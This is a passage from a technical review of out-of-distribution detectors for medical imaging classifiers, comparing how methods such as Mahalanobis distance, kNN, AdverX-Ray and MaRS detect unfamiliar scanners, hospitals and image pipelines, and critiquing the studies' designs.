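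Detectors can perform much worse when the disease is unfamiliar but the anatomy stays the same. Cao and colleagues trained classifiers on ten chest findings and held back X-rays with four others, including pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. They tested accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and no method did significantly better than chance in every repeated trial. The same benchmark defines wrongly prepared images to include poor contrast and changes in acquisition protocol, but its chest X-ray tests for this category covered only different views and X-rays of children. Its good results there therefore don't show whether detectors can reject images from unfamiliar scanners.

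A detector might also make the opposite mistake and reject good X-rays from other sources. *Chester* (2019) describes a chest X-ray tool that runs in a web browser and checks for outliers with an autoencoder. With one measure of reconstruction error, the check seemed unable to distinguish chest X-rays in an outside pneumonia collection from everyday photographs. A second measure, which compares the structure of each image with that of its reconstruction, could separate them.

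Almughamisi and colleagues also applied their classifier to CheXpert, where its average AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.953 on VinBigData. A warning from the detector would have been useful here, but the team tested it only on limb X-rays and left other kinds of OOD image to future work.

### Misfiled images

The easy test still matters because hospitals do make this kind of mistake. Wollek and colleagues describe how a knee X-ray could reach a chest classifier. Staff label and archive images partly by hand, and they can mix up the labels when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed. If the hospital uses the classifier to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a confident false finding on a knee X-ray could delay the reading of another patient's collapsed lung. Wollek and colleagues give no figure for how often this happens. Checking the body part recorded in the file would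 not help if the record is wrong, but a detector examines the image itself.

A hospital could also train a classifier to name the body part and the view, since it knows these mistakes in advance and has examples of them. But a distance-based detector can also react to problems that nobody anticipated. Many of the chest X-rays that the test counted as FRODO's false alarms had a badly framed beam, an artefact or a foreign object, and a radiographer might have wanted to look at some of them again.

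## Can detectors recognise images from another hospital, scanner or image pipeline?

The cleanest test would be to X-ray the same patients on both a familiar machine and an unfamiliar one, but the extra radiation would be hard to justify. Researchers instead compare existing image collections, which differ in patients, illnesses and posture as well as machine. A high AUROC therefore shows that a detector can separate the two collections, but not that it responded to the scanner.

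### CT scans from other collections

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, tested Mahalanobis distance on chest CT scans. Their segmentation network marks each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as lesion or healthy tissue instead of giving one diagnosis for the whole scan. They trained it on 160 scans of COVID-19 patients from several centres and countries, and kept another 39 as ID test scans. The OOD scans were 50 from the Mosmed collection and 20 from the Radiopedia collection.

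The network processes a scan in overlapping patches. For each patch, the team took the features from the middle of the network, where the image is most compressed, and averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remained. This saved time, because estimating a covariance matrix took just over a minute with 10,000 features but almost two hours with 20,000. They then fitted a single Gaussian to all the training patches, measured each new patch's distance from it, and averaged the distances over the scan. Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues had proposed the method in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2021), and the later paper added more kinds of OOD scan.

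The threshold accepted 95% of the training scans. "Accepted" below is the share of OOD scans under the threshold:

| OOD scans | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Accepted, softmax | Accepted, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosmed and Radiopedia | 0.61 | 0.96 | 84% | 4% |
| ID test scans with added artefacts | 0.55 | 0.83 | 94% | 45% |
| ID test scans, rescaled, rotated or moved | 0.56 | 0.89 | 89% | 24% |
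| The team's own COVID-19 patients | 0.86 | 0.93 | 42% | 14% |
| The team's own patients without COVID-19 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 62% | 18% |
| Spleen scans | 0.89 | 0.96 | 85% | 7% |

Mahalanobis distance separated the two outside collections from the ID scans as well as it separated spleen scans. But the outside collections differ from the training collection, and from each other, in many ways. Slices are on average 4.8 mm apart in the training collection, 8 mm in Mosmed and 1 mm in Radiopedia. The software resamples scans to adjust for this, which may leave its own trace. González and colleagues also list the patient population and the way doctors outlined the lesions as possible reasons for the network's poorer results on these scans. They say they cannot tell with confidence why the detector flagged a scan.

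The second and third rows avoid this problem because the team altered the same 39 test scans by computer, so the patients, hospitals and lesions stayed the same. The detector did clearly worse on the altered scans, accepting 45% of those with added ghosting, spikes, blur or noise. Most of the badly segmented scans it missed had only weak artefacts. A real change of scanner may look quite different from these simulations, but the result suggests that some of the near-perfect separation of Mosmed and Radiopedia came from differences other than image quality.

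In the team's own scans, the detector flagged 86% of the new patients with COVID-19 and 82% of those without it. All of its training scans showed COVID-19, so a detector sensitive to the disease should have accepted many more of the patients who had it. Evidently it reacted mainly to something the two groups shared, such as the hospital's scanners or protocols. The segmentation network, however, did much worse on the patients without COVID-19.

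The detector also rejected more ID scans than intended. The paper reports a detection error (the average of the share of ID scans rejected and the share of OOD scans accepted) of 0.09 for the two outside collections. If the detector accepted 4% of the OOD scans, it must have rejected about 14% of the ID scans, nearly three times the 5% that the threshold was meant to allow. This is probably because González and colleagues set the threshold on training scans instead of held-out ones. With another network design, the detector accepted no OOD scans, but the same calculation implies that it rejected 74% of ID scans, which would have made it useless to a hospital.

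We can't assume that a COVID-19 classifier would give similar results. A segmentation network has to record where things are in the scan, so its features probably keep detail that a classifier could discard. Each scan also supplies many patches, which makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate than it would be from one embedding per patient. A segmentation can also be partly right. González and colleagues measured its overlap with the doctors' outlines on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything below 0.6 as poor. Many of the OOD scans that the detector flagged scored above 0.6.

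### X-rays from other machines

In *AdverX-Ray*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the machine by using only BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection of X-rays that one research team published from COVID-19 patients in the Valencia region. They sorted the X-rays into 29 groups by machine model. Each of the five largest groups served in turn as the ID set, with 70% of its images for training and 30% for testing. The OOD images came from the other 28 models.

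AdverX-Ray does not measure a distance in latent space. It has two parts that train against each other:

1. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to reconstruct small patches of X-rays and to invent new ones.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real patches from the VAE's reconstructions and inventions.

The reconstructions tend to lack fine detail, and invented patches often have too much of it. To reject both, the discriminator has to learn fairly precisely how much fine detail a real image from the familiar machine contains. After training, the team discards the VAE and uses only the discriminator. It scores 64 random patches from the central part of an X-ray, and their average is the score for the image. Leaving out the edges avoids black margins and probably many of the laterality markers.

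The discriminator processes all patches of one X-ray together and rescales their features by their shared mean and spread, so the score can depend on properties of the whole image that are not visible in a single patch.

The team compared it with an ordinary VAE and with GLOW, a generative model that computes how probable an image is:

| Familiar machine | Images | VAE | GLOW | AdverX-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
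| Siemens | 507 | 0.497 | 0.314 | 0.963 |
| Konica Minolta | 418 | 0.306 | 0.342 | 0.963 |
| Philips | 357 | 0.388 | 0.189 | 0.961 |
| GE | 306 | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.924 |
| GMM | 276 | 0.623 | 0.906 | 0.997 |

AdverX-Ray's average AUROC was 0.962. When GLOW was trained on images from the Philips machine, it ranked images from other machines as more familiar than the Philips images about 81% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues had found the same failure with images of house numbers. Here it happened with only some machines, so a hospital could not have predicted it.

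The average FPR@95 was 19.7%, but the paper does not specify whether this is the share of unfamiliar images accepted or of familiar images rejected. Increasing the number of patches to 512 helped a little, raising the AUROC to 0.967 and lowering the FPR@95 to 16.9%.

Even in this test, more than the machine changed, because BIMCV-COVID-19+ covers several hospitals, each with its own machines and patients. If one machine model served mainly intensive-care wards, most of its images would be AP views of very sick people lying down, and a detector could recognise those instead of the machine. Caetano and colleagues describe the split into training and test images only by percentage. The collection has more than two X-rays per patient on average, so if the same person appeared in both parts, the ID test images would have resembled the training images more closely than images of new patients would.

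In a second experiment, the team X-rayed a clock instead of patients, using a single Philips system and varying the dose and the distance between the X-ray source and the plate. AdverX-Ray detected every change with an AUROC of at least 0.995. GLOW averaged 0.976 and the VAE 0.888, compared with 0.527 and 0.560 on the chest X-rays. Caetano and colleagues think these two models concentrate on the finest detail, which changes with the dose but does not reliably distinguish manufacturers. A hospital that chose GLOW because of the clock test would have a detector little better than chance at recognising images from new machines.

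AdverX-Ray shows that chest X-rays contain enough information to recognise an unfamiliar machine without any examples from it. Its comparison left out Mahalanobis distance and kNN, so it doesn't show whether the embeddings of a COVID-19 classifier also contain that information. The discriminator uses only the pixels, so it would give the same warning whether or not a change affects the classifier.

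### From adults to children

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, went back to latent distances, but with embeddings from a general-purpose vision network that nobody had trained to diagnose X-rays. They trained a small autoencoder to compress each embedding $z$ to 128 numbers and rebuild it as $\hat z$. The difference is the residual, $r = z - \hat z$. Their score is a Mahalanobis distance for the residual:

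$$S(x) = r^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\, r$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals of ID images. An ordinary reconstruction error sums the squared entries of $r$ with equal weight. The MaRS score gives more weight to errors in directions where the autoencoder rarely makes them on ID images, so a small but unusual error can raise the score more than a large but common one.

The method needs no diagnostic labels, while Mahalanobis++ needs them to calculate the class means. Di Salvo and colleagues tested both on chest X-rays, with adults as the ID images and children from another collection as the OOD images. They also tested them on microscope images of tumour cells, where the covariate shift came from a change of imaging device:

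| Score | Children's chest X-rays | Cell images from other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.716 | 0.467 |
| kNN | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Ordinary reconstruction error | 0.927 | 0.865 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.931 | 0.926 |
| MaRS | 0.940 | 0.934 |

All four scores based on the embeddings did much better than softmax confidence, and they performed similarly on the X-rays. Scaling the residuals by their variance raised the AUROC of ordinary reconstruction error by 0.013. Averaged over five tests, MaRS beat Mahalanobis++ by 0.007, which the paper reports as statistically significant. The significance calculation uses three runs of each test, but Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run, so there are effectively only five comparisons, of which MaRS won three.

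The X-ray result is weak evidence that the detector can recognise a different scanner. Children's chests are smaller than adults' and have different proportions, and the children's images came from another hospital with its own machines and processing. Any of these differences could explain the AUROC of 0.94. Images of children from the adults' hospital, or of adults from the children's hospital, would have helped to separate the explanations. The microscope images are better evidence that latent distances can detect a change of device, though they are very different from X-rays.

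*Chester*, the web tool, has the same problem. Its developers trained the detector on NIH images, and it tended to mark an outside pneumonia collection as outlying. That collection consists of 5,232 X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou. To test whether these images were really unfamiliar or the detector was at fault, the developers made the cut-off stricter. The classifier did better on the images that remained, so the flags gave some indication of where it would perform poorly, but stricter cut-offs also discarded more X-rays.

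They also scored each image by the distance of its latent code from zero. Their autoencoder's training pushes the codes of X-rays towards a Gaussian centred on zero, so they expected unfamiliar images to have codes further away. This score missed most of the outliers, including images that were not chest X-rays. The encoder is never trained on unfamiliar images, so nothing forces their codes away from the centre. The latent distances in *MaRS* had the advantage of coming from a network that had already learned to distinguish many kinds of picture.

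### Filtering images before training

A developer can also use a detector on training data. Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection*, considered a hospital that has only 20 or 40 labelled X-rays and borrows unlabelled ones from elsewhere. They used MixMatch, a training method that predicts labels for the borrowed images and trains the classifier on those predictions. The labelled images combined COVID-19 cases from journals and websites with negative cases from Indiana. In the mismatched sets, the 90 unlabelled images were all negative and came wholly or partly from other collections.

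Adding training images from an unsuitable source greatly reduced accuracy. Trained on 40 labelled images alone, the network AlexNet was right 78.5% of the time. Adding X-rays from a clinic in Costa Rica reduced this to 50.1%, which is chance on a balanced test. The paper's summary gives the loss as almost 30%. A DenseNet's accuracy fell even more, from 85.1% to 49.3%.

The team then mixed Costa Rican images into other borrowed sets and tried to filter them out. They compared each borrowed image's features with those of images from the target hospital, using either a Mahalanobis distance or a histogram for every feature. The histogram method multiplies together how common each feature value is, as if the features were independent, and rejects the images with the lowest product. Both methods used features from a network trained on everyday photographs. These are the DenseNet's accuracies with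 40 labelled images:

| Borrowed images | No filter | Softmax filter | Histogram filter | Mahalanobis filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% Chinese, 35% Costa Rican | 58.8% | 51.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| 35% Chinese, 65% Costa Rican | 49.8% | 49.8% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| 65% Indiana, 35% Costa Rican | 50.4% | 50.0% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| 35% Indiana, 65% Costa Rican | 50.1% | 49.9% | 75.8% | 72.9% |

Every filter removed the same number of images, so the two feature-based filters probably found most of the Costa Rican ones and the softmax filter did not. The team chose that number to match the share of Costa Rican images, which a developer would not know in practice, and left the choice of threshold to later work.

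The Costa Rican images were also easy to spot, because they have a black frame. The paper reports distances between whole collections, based on their feature densities. The Costa Rican collection was 30.9 units from the labelled images and the Chinese one only 2.06, although all the Chinese patients were children. The frame apparently changed the features far more than the patients' ages did. The experiment therefore shows that the filters can detect a crude difference in the image pipeline, but not how well they would detect a subtler one.

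Filtering the borrowed images also never worked better than leaving them all out. With 40 labelled images, even the best filtered results, 81.2% for the DenseNet and 76.1% for AlexNet, were lower than those without borrowed images. The filtered Chinese mixture did better than 90 purely Chinese images, which had reduced the DenseNet to 73.5%. Part of the benefit of filtering may be that fewer mismatched images remained.

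The Mahalanobis result is also surprising because the team had fewer than 200 images from the target hospital and up to 1,024 features, so the covariance matrix could not have had an ordinary inverse. The paper gives the usual formula and mentions no correction. The software may have used an approximate inverse instead, which could affect the ranking of the images.

### When only the processing changes

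A change of software can alter a classifier's predictions even when a hospital keeps the same machines and patients. In a small example from *Chester*, the developers moved their classifier from the program in which they had trained it to one that runs in a web browser. The two versions agreed almost perfectly when given identical inputs. But the browser shrank the X-rays slightly differently, which changed the predictions on 20 test images by 3% on average and by up to 20%. A radiologist comparing the two shrunken images might well have noticed no difference. The developers did not report whether their detector would have flagged it.

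Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, doubt that latent distances are suited to such changes. Training teaches a network to ignore whatever does not help with the diagnosis, they argue, so its latent space may suppress the very irregularities that cause errors. They therefore analyse the image itself. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into waves, from broad shadows (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). Their profile of an image is the average strength of the waves at each frequency $r$:

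$$P(r) = \frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega(r)} |F(u,v)|$$

$F$ is the Fourier transform and $\Omega(r)$ is the set of waves with frequency $r$, whatever their direction. Two images count as similar if their profiles have the same shape, even if one image has stronger contrast overall. Blurring an X-ray lowers the high-frequency end of the profile, and sensor noise raises it.

Halimi and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert, pooled test images from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and grouped them by profile. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label mix, in some cases almost twice as much. It was often much lower on X-rays with very unusual profiles than on the rest, but on PadChest it was higher for two of the three findings. An unusual profile therefore seems to indicate that the classifier will perform differently,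 but not always worse. They did not test whether the profile could identify a new hospital or scanner.

Their argument about latent space is partly right. González and colleagues compared layers of their segmentation network and found that the AUROC for the two outside collections was 0.96 in the middle of the network but only 0.50 at the end. The last features, which are closest to the output, contained no usable trace of the collection. The first layer also did worse than the middle, at 0.81, although it should have lost the least information, so how the score summarises the features must matter as well as what the network has kept. A network trained for another purpose, like the one in *MaRS*, was not trained to discard what is irrelevant to a chest diagnosis, but a flag based on it is also less informative about what the diagnostic classifier computes.

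### Adult patients at different hospitals

Few published studies test whether a latent-space detector can tell apart adult chest X-rays from different hospitals, which is the case a hospital buying a COVID-19 classifier would care about most. The images do contain information about their source, since Dack and Dai trained a network that identified an image's collection almost without error. But they trained it on examples from every collection, whereas a detector has to recognise images from a new hospital without having been trained on any of them.

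Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one classifier still ranked patients with fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) fairly well, but at the threshold chosen on NIH images it found fewer than 1% of them, compared with 42% at the NIH. A warning that the images were unfamiliar would have been useful there. The team examined heat maps and the classifiers' confidence but did not measure distances between embeddings, although their data would suit such a test.

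They did find that the heat maps differed between hospitals. For each finding that a classifier reported, they calculated how strongly its heat map concentrated on the chest. At Stanford, a DenseNet's maps were less concentrated than at the NIH for five of six findings, while a vision transformer's were more concentrated overall. These differences are between averages over many images, so a hospital could not use them to flag a single X-ray.

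Even a latent-distance test on these images could still separate the hospitals by recognising the view or older patients. About 38% of the NIH test images are AP views, compared with 84% of the Stanford images that have a recorded view. The Hanoi images are all PA. The typical patient is 48 years old at the NIH and 62 at Stanford. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* compares four collections using only PA images, which removes the difference in view. A detector study could do the same and also match patients by age and diagnosis.

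It would also need a comparison within the first hospital. If a detector flags 60% of the X-rays from a new hospital, that rate is harder to attribute to the change of hospital if it also flags 50% of those from a second machine at the first hospital than if it flags only 5%. Researchers could start with the machine labels in BIMCV-COVID-19+, running the same images through an existing COVID-19 classifier and calculating the Mahalanobis and kNN distances that Caetano and colleagues left out.

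## Does a detector that works in one setting work in the next?

A hospital choosing a detector will rarely find a published test that used its own kind of image, network and change of source, so it has to judge from results in other settings. Those results often disagree. A detector can rank first on one set of images and last on another, even with the same formula.

### From photographs to chest X-rays

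Berger and colleagues compared several detectors on photographs and then on chest X-rays. For the photographs, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as OOD images, a test Lee and colleagues had also used. For the X-rays, they used the two tests described earlier, in which a classifier trained on two conditions from CheXpert receives X-rays of other conditions.

One of the detectors was ODIN, which changes the incoming image before scoring it. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's highest probability, then computes softmax confidence at a high temperature. The method relies on the assumption that this shift raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. These are the AUROCs:

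| Detector | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Softmax confidence, average of several networks | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four methods on photographs and the worst on fractures. The team first suspected that it did poorly on fractures because of the number of features, since the layer they used had 401,408 values in the X-ray network and 40,960 in the photograph network. But when they shrank the layer, the AUROC fell from 0.60 to about 0.55. A full covariance matrix for 401,408 features would have about 81 billion separate entries, so the team must have simplified the calculation somewhere. If they first averaged each grid of values into one number, as Lee and colleagues did, the detector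 had only 128 features even before they shrank the layer, and the experiment hardly tested their suspicion.

Their plots of the embeddings suggest another reason. The CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters with the house numbers outside them, while the two chest conditions overlapped with each other and with the fractures. The X-ray classifiers were also deeper and narrower, and less accurate, at 89% and 76% compared with 95% for the photographs, so we can't attribute the result to X-rays as such. The OOD images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the tests don't show what would happen at a new hospital.

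ODIN was the only method that did well on all three tests, and Berger and colleagues called it consistently beneficial, but it did poorly in later studies. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tuned ODIN on the same kinds of OOD image they tested it on, and its AUROC on CheXpert was still only between 0.60 and 0.70. In the medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, it averaged 0.54 on near-OOD images, about the same as softmax confidence. Later work gives more support to the warning against choosing a detector by its results on photographs.

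### Which layer to measure

Berger and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer, the usual choice. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested whether other layers would do better; Kamnitsas had also worked on the earlier study. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish an enlarged heart from a pneumothorax, pasted artificial objects into held-out X-rays, and measured the distance after every operation in the network. Because the altered images differed from the ID images only in the pasted objects, differences between patients or hospitals could not affect the result.

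Grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image were easiest to detect in early layers and hard to detect in the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Optimising a weighted sum of layers to detect one object made detection of the other worse.

They then turned to real differences, for which they labelled half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays by hand. One set of classifiers learned to recognise pleural effusion on X-rays without any medical devices, and X-rays showing pacemakers served as OOD images. Another set learned the same task on men's X-rays, with women's X-rays as OOD images. The researchers divided each network into four parts and gave each part its own score:

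$$D_b(x) = \sum_{\ell \in L_b} \frac{D_\ell(x) - m_\ell}{s_\ell}$$

Here $L_b$ is the set of layers in part $b$, $D_\ell(x)$ is the Mahalanobis score at layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score on the training images. Subtracting one and dividing by the other stops a layer with large distances from dominating the sum. The AUROCs below for the four parts use only the layers that follow a ReLU, which generally did better than the operations just before it:

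| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG-16 | Women, ResNet-18 | Women, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Part 1 (earliest) | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| Part 2 | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.662 |
| Part 3 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| Part 4 (latest) | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
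| Best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.763 |

Mahalanobis distance on the last hidden layer did worse than softmax confidence in all four columns, which confirms the weak result Berger and colleagues found on CheXpert. A developer who tried only this layer might have given up on the method, although an earlier layer of the same network raised the AUROC by 0.17 or more.

Anthony and Kamnitsas conclude that no single layer suits every change and that a good system would use several detectors at different depths. Their results on artificial objects support this more strongly than their results on real X-rays. On the real X-rays, a developer who always used the fourth part of the network would have lost very little accuracy. That part was best for both pacemakers and women in VGG-16, and in ResNet-18 the third part was best for women by only 0.016. The artificial squares, however, were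 easiest to detect early in the network. Developers can't know in advance whether the next unfamiliar image will resemble a pacemaker or a square, which is a reason to use detectors at several depths.

Other studies also found their best layer before the end of the network, but at different depths. Çallı and colleagues found it at the third of five depths, and González and colleagues found it in the middle of a segmentation network.

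To test several detectors together, Anthony and Kamnitsas gave each of four parts of a ResNet-18 its own threshold and flagged an image if any part's score exceeded its threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged. The four detectors reached 71.4% on pacemakers and women together, compared with 68.1% for an optimised sum of layers with a single threshold. They chose all the thresholds using the OOD images themselves, and they describe the result as an upper bound. Tuning four thresholds this way also allows a closer fit to those images than tuning one.

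Using several detectors, like the four scores that Almughamisi and colleagues combined, can also raise more false alarms. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, four independent detectors could each flag only about 1.3% of ID images, so each would also miss more OOD images. Detectors in neighbouring parts of one network probably flag many of the same images, which would reduce the extra false alarms but also the benefit of having several detectors.

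### Twenty-four detectors on three kinds of medical image

Gutbrod and colleagues tested far more detectors. Their benchmark covers 24 post-hoc methods and 14 datasets from three medical fields, but no chest X-rays. One classifier distinguishes dividing tumour cells from lookalikes and other tissue in microscope images. Another identifies the instrument in frames from gallbladder surgery, and a third uses brain MRI to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition.

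Two of the tests come close to changing only the scanner. In the microscope test, the OOD images show the same type of human breast cancer as the training images but come from two other scanners. In the brain test, the team withheld every scan from one of eight MRI devices. The table includes Residual, which measures the part of an embedding that PCA leaves out, and ViM, which combines this measure with the classifier's logits.

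| Detector | Cells, second scanner | Cells, third scanner | Brain MRI, withheld scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.569 | 0.603 | 0.926 |
| Residual | 0.579 | 0.627 | 0.939 |
| ViM | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.976 |
| kNN | 0.567 | 0.592 | 0.976 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.545 |

At the last hidden layer, Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance at recognising a new microscope scanner and fairly good at recognising a new MRI scanner. The difference is clearer in FPR@95. In this benchmark, FPR@95 must be the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, because every value for the cell images is a multiple of 1/251 and there were 251 ID test images. With the threshold set this way, the detector would wrongly flag 224 of the 251 ID images in the test with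 the second microscope scanner, and 40 of 181 in the test with the MRI scanner.

The MRI result may somewhat overstate the detector's performance. The collection follows people over time, so many have several scans, and Gutbrod and colleagues say only that they split the data randomly into training and test sets. If the same people appeared in both sets, the test scans from devices used in training would lie unusually close to the training scans. The withheld device also stored its images in a different orientation, which the team corrected.

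The near-OOD and far-OOD results also varied with the kind of image:

| Detector | Near: cells | Near: surgery | Near: brain | Far: cells | Far: surgery | Far: brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.515 | 1.000 |
| Residual | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.924 | 0.573 | 1.000 |
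| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.848 | 0.553 | 1.000 |
| kNN | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.902 | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.809 | 0.325 | 0.785 |

Methods that use only embeddings led in all three fields. Their average near-OOD AUROC was 0.661 for cells, 0.707 for surgery and 0.921 for brain MRI, compared with 0.558, 0.495 and 0.521 for methods that use only the classifier's outputs. Much of the lead on cells comes from the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, without which the embedding methods' average there would be 0.609.

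That detector mostly detects differences in scanner. Seven of the near-OOD sets show other types of tumour. Its AUROC was at least 0.989 on the five that also differ in scanner or staining, but 0.715 and 0.738 on the two from the same scanner, institute and staining protocol as the training images. Gutbrod and colleagues call the high AUROCs potentially misleading because a doctor might take them as evidence that the detector can recognise an unfamiliar tumour. A hospital worried about a new scanner would see the same sensitivity as an advantage.

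In the surgery results, far-OOD images were harder to detect than near-OOD ones, the reverse of the usual order. Bowel polyps count as far-OOD for a classifier of gallbladder instruments, but Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer had an AUROC of only 0.402 on them, so it tended to place them closer to the training data than actual gallbladder surgery. The polyp images probably landed near the classifier's class for frames without an instrument, since nearly all of them contain none. A detector can therefore miss images that are obviously wrong to a person, even though chest X-ray detectors achieved high scores on knees and hands.

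On frames with moderate surgical smoke, kNN had an AUROC of 0.240, so it usually rated smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones. The team suggests that the classifier mostly encodes the instruments and little of the smoke elsewhere in the frame. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one so far below it. The way the team split the videos may explain the rest. All the clear test frames come from one operation that supplied no training images, while the smoky ones come from five operations, four of which supplied training images. A smoky frame from a familiar operation may well lie closer to the training images than a clear frame from a new one.

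### Do photographs and medical images need different detectors?

Gutbrod and colleagues also ran the 24 methods on ImageNet. The table compares the average near-OOD AUROC over their three medical fields with the one on photographs. SCALE, the best method on ImageNet, rescales the embedding before computing the energy:

| Detector | Medical images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.961 | 0.545 |
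| ViM | 0.807 | 0.721 |
| Residual | 0.798 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| kNN | 0.716 | 0.711 |
| SCALE | 0.597 | 0.814 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.532 | 0.760 |

Three of the four best detectors on medical images were the three worst on ImageNet, and SCALE ranked only tenth on medical images. A developer who used the ImageNet results to pick a detector would have made a bad choice for all three medical classifiers.

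The team offers two possible reasons. Pixel brightness varies less in their cell and surgery images than in ImageNet (a standard deviation of about 0.15 versus 0.23), and medical classifiers usually have few classes. Either could make the training embeddings more compact and distances from them more informative, but the team did not vary these properties separately. Another possible reason is that ImageNet embeddings vary in length, which Müller and Hein corrected by normalising them. The benchmark used the original version without normalisation, so its low score on ImageNet may reflect a fixable problem.

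Knowing that an image is medical evidently does not tell a developer which detector to use, or even whether to use latent distances or classifier outputs. Berger and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance, a latent distance, performed best on photographs but poorly on chest X-rays. Di Salvo and colleagues' MaRS did well on children's chest X-rays but was near chance on dermatoscopy (magnified images of skin).

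### The effect of the network and its training

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied this dependence on photographs, where they could vary the network and its training more freely. They used a convolutional network and a vision transformer, three training methods and four training datasets. For each setting they identified the group of detectors statistically indistinguishable from the best, because small differences between the top detectors can be due to chance.

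On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes performed best on near-OOD images. Scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew less similar to the training data. On transformers, most of the leading scores measured a residual or a reconstruction error. Krumpl and colleagues trained the same network design on ImageNet in 56 ways and found that none of 21 detectors was best for all 56 trained networks. A hospital could therefore need a different detector after a supplier retrains its classifier, even if the images and the network design stay the same.

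Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier described each network by eight measures of neural collapse, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean and how evenly the class means are spaced. Networks with similar measures tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. They then used one convolutional network to train a model that predicts a shortlist of good detectors from the eight measures, and applied the model to another network. The shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest single detector did.

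This would help a hospital because the prediction needs no OOD images from the new network. But the researchers judged each shortlist by its best member, and a developer would not know which detector that was. A list of five also has more chances to include a good detector than the single detector does.

Some of the eight numbers would also be useless for a classifier of COVID-19 against pneumonia. If the two classes have $N_1$ and $N_2$ training images and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, their distances from the overall mean $\mu$ are

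$$\mu_1 - \mu = \frac{N_2}{N}(\mu_1 - \mu_2), \qquad \mu_2 - \mu = -\frac{N_1}{N}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

In a network with two classes, the class means, measured from the overall mean, always point in exactly opposite directions, and the ratio of their lengths depends only on the number of images in each class. Three of the eight measurements concern the angles and relative lengths of the class means, so they don't reflect anything the network has learned. Someone would have to test the approach on two-class medical networks before a hospital could rely on it.

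### Tuning a detector on known OOD images

Many detectors have settings, such as which layer to use, how much weight to give each layer or how much to change each pixel. Developers often choose these settings by testing the detector on OOD images, which raises the reported score. For example, Lee and colleagues' detector rejected images of house numbers far more reliably when they tuned it on house numbers than when they tuned it on altered photographs.

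Part of such a gain can be luck. Suppose a network has 50 layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.60, and that a small test set makes each measured value vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured AUROC will then be about 0.645. The real effect would be smaller because neighbouring layers give similar scores, but it still inflates results such as the "best single layer" figures that Anthony and Kamnitsas report, which they mark as a theoretical upper bound.

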